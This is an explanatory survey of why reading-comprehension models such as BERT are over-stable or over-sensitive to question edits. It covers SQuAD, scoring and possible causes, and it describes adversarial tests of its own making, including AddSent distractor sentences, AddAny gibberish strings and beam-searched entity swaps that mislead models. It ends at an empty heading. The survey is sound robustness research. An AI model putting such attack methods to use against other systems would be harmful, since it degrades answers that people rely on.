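# Over-confidence and over-sensitivity in machine reading comprehension, and whether linguistic knowledge can reduce both

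## What a reading-comprehension model does, and the two ways it goes wrong

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question about a given passage. The model either marks part of the passage as its answer or writes one out. Researchers use the task to test how well computer systems understand language, since a person who can answer questions about a page has presumably understood it. Models that score well still fail in two opposite ways. They are over-confident when they give the same answer even though a changed word has altered the question's meaning, and over-sensitive when they give a different answer to a question that has been reworded but means the same thing. Most attempted fixes have addressed only one of these failures. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) tried to address both by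 adding knowledge of which words are synonyms and which are opposites to models that had learned only from text.

### The dataset

Much of this research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, sampled 536 prominent articles from English Wikipedia, split them into 23,215 paragraphs, and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the text. For example, in one paragraph precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to the question of what causes it to fall is the single word "gravity". The first release held 107,785 question-answer pairs, and most later work uses a slightly revised version, SQuAD 1.1.

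The crowdworkers had instructions to use their own words, and the interface disabled copy and paste, so their questions are often worded differently from the passage. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 examples by hand, they found that a third required matching synonyms between question and passage, and that the sentence structure differed in 64%. Ordinary SQuAD questions therefore already give a model some practice in recognising the same meaning in different words.

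Training on SQuAD 1.1 gives a model little practice in noticing that a small difference matters. Every question has an answer in its paragraph, so Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model can pick the span that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. To address this, they created SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote these too, and had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and, separately, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

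In SQuAD 2.0, about a third of the 130,319 training questions have no answer, as do about half of those in the development and test sets. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable. Half contained a swapped name, number or date, an antonym, or a negation, all small edits that change meaning. Seven were answerable, so some of the labels are wrong.

### How a model arrives at an answer

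BERT, a language model from Google that researchers adapt to particular tasks with a little extra training, shows the usual mechanism. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe it, the question and the passage go into the network as one sequence. For each word *i* of the passage the network computes a vector $T_i$, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The adaptation to SQuAD adds only two more vectors, $S$ for "start" and $E$ for "end". The probability that the answer starts at word *i* is

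$$P_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_j e^{S \cdot T_j}}$$

The product $S \cdot T_i$ is a score for word *i* as a starting point. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials, which makes them all positive, and dividing by the sum, which makes them add up to 1 over the passage. The model computes end probabilities the same way, with $E$ in place of $S$. A span from *i* to *j* has the score $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, and the model returns the highest-scoring span whose end does not come before its start. Training raises the probability of the correct start and end.

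The probability of a whole span is the start probability multiplied by the end probability. In an invented example, if "New" has a probability of 0.8 as the start and "York" 0.9 as the end, "New York" gets 0.72. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) use this rule for an earlier model, BiDAF, in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*. They call the underlying figures "pseudo-probability distributions", with good reason, because a softmax always makes the candidates' probabilities add up to 1. The 0.72 therefore reflects how far "New York" outscores the rest of the passage, not whether the passage supports it. A model built for SQuAD 1.1 cannot decline to answer, so it marks some span even when the question is about something the passage never mentions.

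To let a model decline, researchers add a candidate that stands for "no answer". Levy and colleagues append one trainable score to the list of starts and the list of ends, as if the passage had one more word, and the model declines when this extra position outscores the best real span. Devlin and colleagues use the special marker that opens BERT's input as the "no answer" candidate. Their model answers only if the best span outscores "no answer" by more than a threshold, which they choose to maximize F1 on development data. How often a model declines therefore depends partly on a threshold that people set after training. Raising it would make the same network catch more unanswerable questions but also refuse more answerable ones.

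Today's language models write out an answer instead of marking its position in the passage. The prompt contains the passage and the question, and the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability at each step to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Probability is then split between "New York" and "New York City" although they mean the same thing, and "the passage does not say" is another string the model might write. Unlike a span model, a language model can also produce an answer that appears nowhere in the passage.

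### Scoring the answers

Rajpurkar and colleagues defined the two standard measures, exact match (EM) and F1, for SQuAD in 2016. EM is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives credit for partial overlap. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model marks "monsoon trough". Both of the model's words are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has four words, not counting "the", and the model marked two of them, so recall is 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67, while the exact match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts, and the final figure is the average over all questions. On an unanswerable question, declining to answer scores 1 on both measures and anything else scores 0.

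By these measures, the unanswerable questions made the task much harder. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested in 2018 scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and a program that never answers would score 48.9. Later that year, BERT scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, above the human score of 91.2, but was still about six points below the human score on SQuAD 2.0.

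EM and F1 ignore the probability a model assigns to its answer, so a correct answer scores the same at 0.51 as at 0.99. They also score each question separately, so an average doesn't show whether editing a question changed the model's answer. Measuring that requires comparing the model's answers to the original and edited questions.

### New York, Philadelphia and the two failures

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-sentence passage. According to the first sentence, New York has been the largest city in America since the 1790s. According to the second, Philadelphia "had the most population in U.S." in the 1780s. The original question is which city in America was the largest in the 1790s, and the answer is New York. Three edited versions follow.

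| Edit to the question | Right answer | Answer of a model that fails | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "America" becomes "Canada" | none in the passage | New York | over-stability |
| "1790s" becomes "1780s" | Philadelphia | New York | over-stability |
| "1790s" becomes "the nineties of the 18th century", and "America" becomes "the U.S." | New York | Philadelphia | over-sensitivity |

Over-stability is when a model fails to respond to a change in wording that alters the meaning. Over-sensitivity is when it changes its answer even though the new wording means the same thing. The wording changes in the questions about Canada and the 1780s alter the meaning, while the change in the question about the nineties preserves it.

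The edits differ more than the table suggests. Only a model that can decline to answer could get the Canada question right. The 1780s question requires both skills, because the model has to treat 1780s and 1790s as different and also recognize that having the most population in the U.S. is the same as being the largest city in America. The reworded question changes two things, and one of them, "U.S.", appears in the sentence about Philadelphia but not in the one about New York. If a model answers "Philadelphia", we can't tell from this example whether it missed the paraphrase of the date or followed the shared word.

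Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give definitions that make the contrast exact. Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$ and $O(x)$ for the true one, and start from an input that the model gets right. For an edited input $x'$:

- over-sensitivity means $O(x') = O(x)$ but $f(x') \neq f(x)$;
- over-stability means $O(x') \neq O(x)$ but $f(x') = f(x)$.

These definitions come from work on tasks with a few fixed labels, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but they also apply to reading comprehension if answers replace labels. A model that replies "America" to the 1780s question has changed its answer and is still wrong, so it has made an ordinary error and shown neither over-confidence nor over-sensitivity. Researchers must also decide when two spans count as the same answer, because a model that moves from "New York" to "New York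 is the largest city" has changed its span but still names the same city.

### One failure, several names

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, contrasted reading-comprehension models with image classifiers. They called image classifiers oversensitive because noise invisible to people can change their output, and reading-comprehension models overstable because they may treat a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as equivalent to one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, kept both terms and sorted their tests by whether a good system should change its reply. It should when a user's "install Ubuntu" becomes "uninstall Ubuntu", but not when two neighbouring words are accidentally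 swapped. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, preferred "undersensitivity". Chen and colleagues found the existing names confusing and introduced another pair.

| Work | Meaning changes, answer does not | Wording changes, meaning does not, answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | overstability | oversensitivity |
| Niu and Bansal | over-stability | over-sensitivity |
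| Zhou and colleagues | over-confidence | over-sensitivity |
| Welbl and colleagues | undersensitivity | oversensitivity |
| Chen and colleagues | obstinacy | fickleness |

Papers also disagree about which error a given test measures. Jia and Liang tested models by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. The right answer stays the same but the model's answer changes, which looks like over-sensitivity, and Welbl and colleagues list the test among edits that preserve meaning. Jia and Liang call it a test of overstability, because the model mistakes the distractor for a sentence that answers the question and misses the altered name or date in it. Zhou and colleagues agree. Jia and Liang's reading seems better because it is based on the difference the model missed, but anyone comparing results across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

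### Over-stability is not over-confidence

Another problem is that Zhou and colleagues call over-stability "over-confidence", a term that already has a meaning in statistics. In that sense, a model is over-confident if it gives its answers a higher probability than the share of them that is correct. Calibration is the match between that probability and that share. A model can be over-stable without being over-confident in the statistical sense, and vice versa, because over-stability concerns what the model does when an input changes, not how its probabilities compare with its record over many answers.

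A hypothetical model answers "New York" to the Canada question with a probability of 0.30, just ahead of "no answer" at 0.25. Three in ten of the answers it gives at about 0.30 are correct, and its other probabilities are equally accurate. The model is over-stable because it missed the change of country, but it is not over-confident.

A model can be badly over-confident without being over-stable. Suppose a model declines the Canada question, answers "Philadelphia" for the 1780s, and handles every other edit of this kind, but reports a confidence of 0.99 for each answer it gives. On 1,000 ordinary questions it gets only 800 right, and its mistakes have other causes, such as choosing the wrong one of two people in a long sentence.

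Over-stability and over-confidence can also coincide, or seem to. Welbl and colleagues gave a version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 a passage in which the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked for the fort's new name, the model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question, it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99. This is clearly over-stability, but it is weaker evidence of over-confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get one in a hundred answers wrong at 0.99, and Welbl and colleagues were searching specifically for edits that raised the probability.

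Models can also assign high probability to over-sensitive answers. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a BERT model predicted with 99.3% probability that one sentence about employers followed from another. When they replaced "employers" with "employee" in the second sentence, the model gave the same answer with 99.5% probability. When they substituted supposed synonyms instead, it gave a different answer with 94.7% probability, though one substitution changed "continued" to "incessant", so the meaning may have changed. Calling only the first mistake over-confident would obscure the high probability the model assigned to the second.

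### WordNet and ConceptNet

A model needs fairly modest knowledge for the New York questions: that America and the U.S. are the same country, that Canada is another one, and that the 1790s are the nineties of a century. Two public resources, WordNet and ConceptNet, record such knowledge explicitly. WordNet is a hand-built database of word senses and the relations between them. It lists "domestic" and "foreign" as antonyms, for example, and Jia and Liang used that entry to turn a question about domestic television distribution into one about foreign distribution. ConceptNet is a larger graph of everyday relations between words and phrases. Each entry joins two terms with a labelled link, as in Zhou and colleagues' example "1790s /r/IsA/ nineties".

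Such entries need to be used carefully. An "is a" link doesn't show that two expressions mean the same thing, since the 1890s are nineties too. Two words can also be synonyms in one sense but not in another. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" can mean "competition", but not in "the whole race of human kind". The Canada question depends on a pair that no list of opposites would contain, since Canada is not the antonym of America. For such pairs, Zhou and colleagues assume that two different names refer to different things unless they find a sign that the names are equivalent.

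## Theoretical accounts of why one model can show both failures

It isn't obvious how a single model could both miss the change from "America" to "Canada", which seems to show too little response to wording, and stumble over "the nineties of the 18th century", which seems to show too much. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how models represent words, how the training loss treats certainty, what the training questions require, and what happens when developers force a model's output to stay stable. These explanations are compatible, and several may apply to the same model.

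### Distances that do not match meanings

Neural models represent words as vectors learned from text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "America" and "Canada" appear in similar sentences, so replacing one with the other barely changes the representation of the question, and the model tends to give the same answer. Replacing "1790s" with "nineties of the 18th century" changes the representation a lot, so the model has difficulty treating the two as equivalent. Zhou and colleagues call this combination a "representation dilemma".

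Suppose the distance between "America" and "Canada" is 0.2 and the distance between the two names for the decade is 0.9. A simple model treats two expressions as equivalent if their distance is at most some threshold *t*.

| Threshold *t* | "America" and "Canada" | The two names for the decade | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | different (right) | different (wrong) | over-sensitivity |
| from 0.2 to just under 0.9 | same (wrong) | different (wrong) | both |
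| 0.9 or above | same (wrong) | same (right) | over-stability |

No threshold works, because *t* must be below 0.2 for the countries and at least 0.9 for the decade. Anywhere between those values, the model makes both mistakes.

Two studies illustrate the problem because they used near neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, for opposite purposes. Jia and Liang replaced names in a question with their nearest neighbours to get names with different meanings, such as "NBC" for "ABC", while Chen and colleagues used near neighbours as synonyms.

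Unlike a simple threshold, a real network can give a large weight to a small difference, so close vectors make confusion likely but not inevitable. Zhou and colleagues also mention a second possible cause of over-sensitivity: small changes in many dimensions can add up. If each of 300 numbers increases by 0.01 and every weight is 1, the total increases by 3. This helps explain why faint noise can cause an image classifier to make errors, but it is less relevant to paraphrases, which already change the vectors a lot.

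### The objection from contextual models

BERT and later models start with a fixed vector for each word, but each layer adjusts it to the surrounding text, so "bank" ends up with different vectors in sentences about rivers and about loans. The simplest version of the representation account therefore doesn't apply to these models. The distance between "America" and "Canada" can change with context instead of staying at 0.2, and a model can in principle combine the words of "nineties of the 18th century" into a representation close to that of "1790s".

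The adjusted vectors don't necessarily track meaning. Chen and colleagues trained BERT and its variant RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then searched for substitutions to expose each failure. Replacing words with supposed synonyms changed BERT's answer in 37% of attempts, and replacing one word with an antonym left the answer unchanged in 57%. RoBERTa did about as badly, at 31% and 56%. When Chen and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's representations of 500 examples in two dimensions, both the synonym and the antonym versions were close to the originals. Such plots distort distances, so the substitution results are better evidence.

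Those rates are also limited evidence, because some antonyms don't change the right answer, judging sentence pairs differs from answering questions from a passage, and both models are small by current standards. The rates still show that contextual vectors alone don't remove either failure. The other explanations don't depend on fixed word vectors.

### Training that rewards certainty

Most models learn by minimizing negative log-likelihood, also called cross-entropy. For each training question, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss falls from about 0.105 at $p = 0.9$ to about 0.010 at $p = 0.99$, so training keeps pushing the probability towards 1 even though the model may already be choosing the correct answer in both cases.

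In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cite the standard result that the expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so the loss doesn't inherently favour over-confidence. But training sets are finite, so a network that already gets nearly every training example right can still lower its training loss by becoming more certain.

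Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network that classifies small images into 100 categories. Late in training, its loss on test images rose even as its error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so its answers improved while its probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks also had worse calibration. Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality, and size can't be the whole explanation. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, a 2021 theoretical paper, shows that logistic regression, a much simpler model, is over-confident too, with a calibration error that scales as $d/n$, the number of input features divided by the number of training examples.

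This explains high probabilities better than it explains over-stability. Halving all of a model's scores before the softmax would make it less confident, but "New York" would still come first on the Canada question. Label smoothing, which trains a model towards a target somewhat below 1, has a similar limitation. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), it makes models artificially under-confident and doesn't generally improve their calibration.

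In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found a closer connection between confidence and missed changes in meaning. They took SQuAD questions and repeatedly deleted the word that seemed to matter least to a model's prediction, stopping before the answer changed. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another question was where the Broncos practised, and its passage gave the practice sites of both the Broncos and the Panthers. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the probability of the answer's first word rose from 0.90 to 0.92. On average, the questions shrank to 2.27 words. Crowdworkers scored 81 F1 on the full questions and 32 on the shortened ones.

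Feng and colleagues blamed overfitting to the likelihood loss. They trained the model further, rewarding it for spreading its probability across many answers when a question had been cut down. The average shortened question grew to 4.97 words, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. The training objective affects the behaviour, but this experiment doesn't isolate the original loss as the cause, because the further training also introduced many incomplete questions for the first time.

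Likelihood training may also cause over-stability more directly. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that once a few features predict the training labels, the loss does not push a network to use the rest. They trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, one with ten times the radius of the other. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. A second classifier, trained on the part of the representation the first one ignored, didn't have this weakness. The network had therefore kept the relevant information without using it, and they conclude that a lack of data was not the cause.

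### Questions that keywords can answer

In reading comprehension, a few features are often enough to find the answer, because it has the expected type and appears near words from the question. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) gives the example of a SQuAD question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists three buildings with their dates, so a program can find the answer by looking for a date next to "St. Kazimierz Church", without working out what the passage says about building activity.

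Weissenborn and colleagues built a model that mostly ignores word order and scores candidate answers by their type and the question words around them. It reached 56.2 F1 on SQuAD. They also tested a more capable network that reads words in sequence, and marking which passage words appeared in the question raised its F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. When they inspected a fuller version of this network by hand, 44 of 50 correct answers fitted the keyword-and-type rule, and they attributed 35 of 55 errors to it. The errors are better evidence that the network relies on this rule, since a careful reader would also give many answers that sit near the question's keywords.

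The counts of shared words below show how well keyword matching explains the New York example. They leave out function words such as "which", "is" and "in".

| Question | Words shared with the New York sentence | Words shared with the Philadelphia sentence |
|---|---|---|
| original | 4 | 0 |
| "Canada" for "America" | 3 | 0 |
| "1780s" for "1790s" | 3 | 1 |
| "the U.S." and "the nineties of the 18th century" | 2 | 1 |

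A program that picked the sentence with more shared words would choose New York every time. It would miss both changes of meaning, because each removes only one matching word. It would get the reworded question right, but the New York sentence's lead would fall from four shared words to one, and also replacing "largest" with "biggest" would produce a tie. Keyword matching therefore explains over-stability directly, but explains over-sensitivity only when enough of the wording changes.

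Jia and Liang's results fit this pattern. Their distracting sentences always changed at least one word of the question, which removes a larger share of the overlap when the question is short. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases in which a group of BiDAF models resisted the distractor, but 11.8% of the cases in which they failed. The question also shared a run of four words with the original passage more often when the models succeeded (41.5%) than when they failed (21.0%). These are correlations, and such questions may be easier for other reasons.

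Training may entrench shortcuts. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, built two artificial datasets that label which questions a shortcut can answer. Models learned those questions earlier than the harder ones, and a high proportion of them in the training data made it harder for the models to learn more sophisticated reasoning later. It is harder to measure how far this applies to other datasets. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, identified a lack of public test sets designed to expose shortcuts.

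### Enforcing stability around each example

A common remedy for over-sensitivity is to train a model to give the same output for every input within some distance of a training example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that image classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable to changes in meaning than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explained why.

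They call a distance measure aligned with the true labels if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. Formally, with $O$ for the true label, alignment requires

$$dist(x, x_1) < dist(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever} \quad O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \neq O(x).$$

The invented distances violate this condition if they stand for distances between whole questions. The question about the nineties is 0.9 from the original and has the same answer, while the question about Canada is 0.2 away and has a different answer. A radius of 0.9 covers the paraphrase but also forces the model to answer "New York" to the Canada question, and a radius below 0.2 excludes both questions. Unlike the representation account, this argument applies to any model that meets the training goal, however it represents words.

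Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One of them edited 50 images by hand, changing each pixel's brightness by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 88% of the edited images, at least 70% of human judges agreed on a new digit. The team then tested a classifier that was proven to keep its answer under any change of that size for 87% of ordinary test images. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof was correct, but the guarantee required the classifier to keep its answer even when an edit had changed the digit.

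Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in text. They randomly replaced words in BERT's training sentences with near neighbours from GloVe to teach it to ignore such changes. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 67%.

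### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Reducing either over-stability or over-sensitivity doesn't have to increase the other, because a model that answered every question correctly would show neither. The trade-off between them arises when developers enforce stability using a distance measure that doesn't reflect differences in meaning.

Chen and colleagues' other results support this view. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, a different method of adversarial training lowered the success rate of synonym attacks against BERT from 21% to 15% and that of antonym attacks from 45% to 36%. In the other three combinations of model and task they report for this method, synonym attacks became less successful, while the success rate of antonym attacks changed by no more than two percentage points. A method that uses synonyms and antonyms together also reduced both rates below those of ordinary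 training.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfectly aligned distance is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had one, along with a labelled example of each class, could classify any new input by finding the nearest labelled example. Choosing a smaller radius isn't enough either, since even MNIST models trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the data contain stable, predictive features that people wouldn't use. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a fairly good predictor of whether the digit is an 8. This is the visual equivalent of a keyword shortcut, and training for stability can make a model rely on it more.

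But partial improvements don't require a perfect distance. A developer who knows that "America" and "the U.S." name the same country can train a model to ignore that substitution without also training it to ignore a change to "Canada".

### What the explanations predict

The explanations imply different effects for the most obvious remedies. Some of the entries below are inferences from the arguments, not published findings.

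| Explanation | More data of the same kind | A larger model | Outside knowledge of word relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | little help for names that keep appearing in similar contexts | helps if the model separates them in context | helps with the pairs it covers |
| Likelihood training | reduces over-confidence | increases over-confidence if the data stay the same | no direct effect on confidence |
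| Keyword matching | little help | little help while keywords still work | helps if the model has to use it |
| Invariance | no help while the radius stays the same | no help | helps if it replaces the radius |

Keyword matching and the invariance argument both imply that the kind of data matters more than the amount. If the training data included two questions that differed only in "1790s" and "1780s" but had different answers, the keyword rule would fail during training. A model also could not fit both examples while giving the same answer to questions that differ this little. The likelihood account makes no single prediction about today's language models, which are both larger than their predecessors and trained on more data.

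The type of outside knowledge also matters. Synonyms alone would let a keyword matcher count "the U.S." as a match for "America", making it less over-sensitive, but it would still answer "New York" when the question is about Canada. To avoid that error, it would also have to count the mismatch between "Canada" and "America" against the New York sentence.

A network that already does well in training by matching keywords gains little from learning to use an extra input. Zhou and colleagues instead apply their linguistic constraints to the model's output probabilities, arguing that this is more direct than changing its input or intermediate layers. They also expect the constraints to reduce overfitting to the likelihood loss.

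## Tests that change the meaning of the question or the passage

A sentence that repeats most of the question's words but is about something else should mislead a model that finds answers by matching keywords. Jia and Liang tested this in 2017 by adding one such sentence to the end of each passage. Other researchers have edited the question, deleted most of it, or asked about something the passage doesn't cover. All these tests require knowing the right answer after the change, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

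### AddSent

AddSent, Jia and Liang's main method, produces the distracting sentence in four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. Using WordNet antonyms for nouns and adjectives and GloVe neighbours for names and numbers, it turns "domestic" into "foreign" and "ABC" into "NBC". If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the passage as it was.
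2. The program picks a wrong answer of the same type as the right one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and gave each a stock answer, which in this case is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the wrong answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or conflict with the right answer.

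AddSent then tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model. Jia and Liang ran both on 1,000 SQuAD questions. The table gives F1 scores, and the models' AddOneSent average is the mean of the sixteen scores Jia and Liang report.

| | Original passage | AddSent | AddOneSent |
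|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen published models, average | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent, but this overstates how much the added sentences confused them. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of the same question, and with five attempts somebody is likely to slip for an unrelated reason. On AddOneSent people lost only 3.4 points, while the models lost about 29. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the added sentences that had misled a group of BiDAF models, and found only one that could be taken as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which doesn't change the meaning.

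A third method, AddAny, drops the requirement that the added text make sense. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly swaps them for other common words or words from the question, keeping whichever swap most lowers the model's expected F1 score. The resulting gibberish cut the average F1 of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, while AddSent cut it to 31.3.

AddAny's strings work mainly on the model they were built against. Those built against one BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 4.8, but Match-LSTM, another early model, still scored 58.4 on them. AddSent's sentences transferred much better. The ones that worked best against the same BiDAF model reduced its F1 to 34.3 and Match-LSTM's to 32.7. AddSent therefore seems to expose a weakness that the models share, while much of AddAny's extra damage is specific to the model it targets.

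### The dispute over what AddSent measures

Welbl and colleagues group AddSent with typos and other changes that preserve meaning, while Jia and Liang treat it as a test of over-stability, in which the model mistakes the added sentence for one that answers the question. The models' wrong answers support Jia and Liang's view, since in 96.6% of failures the model chose words from the added sentence. People who were right on the original passage but wrong under AddSent chose words from the added sentence in only 27.3% of cases.

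Some kinds of added text can also expose over-sensitivity. AddCommon, a version of AddAny that uses only common words and doesn't draw on the question, lowered the four models' average F1 to 46.1. A string of common words contains no claim that a model could mistake for the answer, so if it changes the model's answer, the failure is better described as over-sensitivity.

The distinction matters when fixing the problem because a model that learned to keep its answer whenever text is added would also keep it when the added sentence corrects an error in the passage.

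### Searching for questions that should change the answer

Welbl and colleagues left the passage alone and altered the question. They trained BERT on SQuAD 2.0, so that it could decline to answer, and then looked for altered questions to which it still gave its old answer. Write $x$ for the passage with the original question, $x'$ for the passage with the altered one, and $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer to the original. An alteration counted as a success if

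$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

So the model had to give its old answer a higher probability than before. This condition is stricter than the definition of over-stability, because a model that repeats its answer with slightly lower probability has also missed the change.

Welbl and colleagues tried two kinds of swap. A part-of-speech swap replaces a word with another of the same grammatical type, so that "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" becomes "Who betrayed the monks in Italy?" An entity swap replaces a name with another of the same kind, such as "Las Vegas" for "Italy". There are an average of 5,126 names per type, too many to try every combination of several swaps, so they used beam search. It tries a limited number of random swaps, keeps the five results that raise the probability most, and makes further swaps to those. The search stops at the first success or after a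 set number of rounds.

The smallest budget allowed 32 candidates and a single swap. At that budget, part-of-speech swaps succeeded on more than 60% of the questions that BERT had answered, and larger budgets raised this to 95%. Entity swaps succeeded on 34% at the smallest budget and on 54.7% with 256 candidates and up to six rounds. A model trained on SQuAD 1.1 was more vulnerable, with entity swaps succeeding on 70% of questions at the smallest budget. Training on unanswerable questions evidently helps, although the comparison is awkward because a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 cannot decline to answer.

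These rates are valid only if the altered question needs a different answer. To check this, Welbl and colleagues read 100 successful alterations of each kind.

| What the altered question was like | Part-of-speech swaps | Entity swaps |
|---|---|---|
| valid: a different answer, or none, is right | 51% | 84% |
| had a syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| made no sense | 24% | 5% |
| had the same right answer as before | 15% | 5% |

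One of the failed alterations replaced "annual" carriage fees with "every year" carriage fees, which means the same thing, so the model was right not to change its answer. If the shares in the sample hold generally, valid entity swaps exist for at least about 46% of questions (84% of 54.7%), and valid part-of-speech swaps for at least about 48% (51% of 95%). The true figures may be higher, because the search stopped at its first success and might have found a valid alteration later. After this correction, the two kinds of swap look about equally effective.

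Altered questions labelled valid can still be unnatural. One was when Tuvalu withdrew from the Bretton Woods Accord, which someone might well ask. Another was which city in Victoria is called the cricket ground of the Delhi Metro Rail Corporation Limited. The model answered "Melbourne", and the probability it gave that answer rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Nobody would ask this, but a model that used the whole question would hardly become more certain when "Australia" was replaced by an Indian railway company.

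Swapping the names of countries, cities and other political places was especially likely to succeed, as we would expect if the representation account is right. Vulnerable questions also had a lower original probability, averaging 72.9% against 83.8% for the rest. Part of that gap probably comes from the test itself, because a probability of 73% is easier to exceed than one of 99%.

### Deleting the question word by word

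Input reduction, the method by which Feng and colleagues shortened a question about Tesla to the word "did", also looks for changes that a model fails to notice. It measures the importance of a word $x_i$ by how much the probability of the model's answer $y$ falls without it:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the question with that word missing. The program recalculates these scores after each deletion. Doing this directly would mean running the model once per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in each word's vector. They also used beam search to find the shortest possible questions.

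The remaining words don't capture the essential meaning of the question. Crowdworkers preferred the shortened SQuAD questions to versions of the same length with words removed at random only 53.7% of the time. Confidence rose in the Tesla example, but average confidence on SQuAD fell slightly.

In the case about where the Broncos practised, though, the model gave the answer's first word a probability of at least 0.90 at every step as words were deleted, down to "Where did practice Super?" When "Where" was deleted too, the probability dropped to 0.40. The model didn't need the team's name but relied on the word indicating that the answer was a place, which is how a keyword-and-type rule would behave.

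As a test of over-stability, input reduction has a weakness that question editing avoids. The model was built for the original SQuAD task, so it had to mark a span even when the question was reduced to "did", for which no span is right. Welbl and colleagues similarly objected that it is unclear what a model should do with text no person would write. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), an experiment on language models, is similarly hard to interpret. It removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from prompts containing worked examples without changing what the output stated, but much of a worked example may be redundant, and ignoring redundant text isn't a mistake.

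### Distracting text and language models

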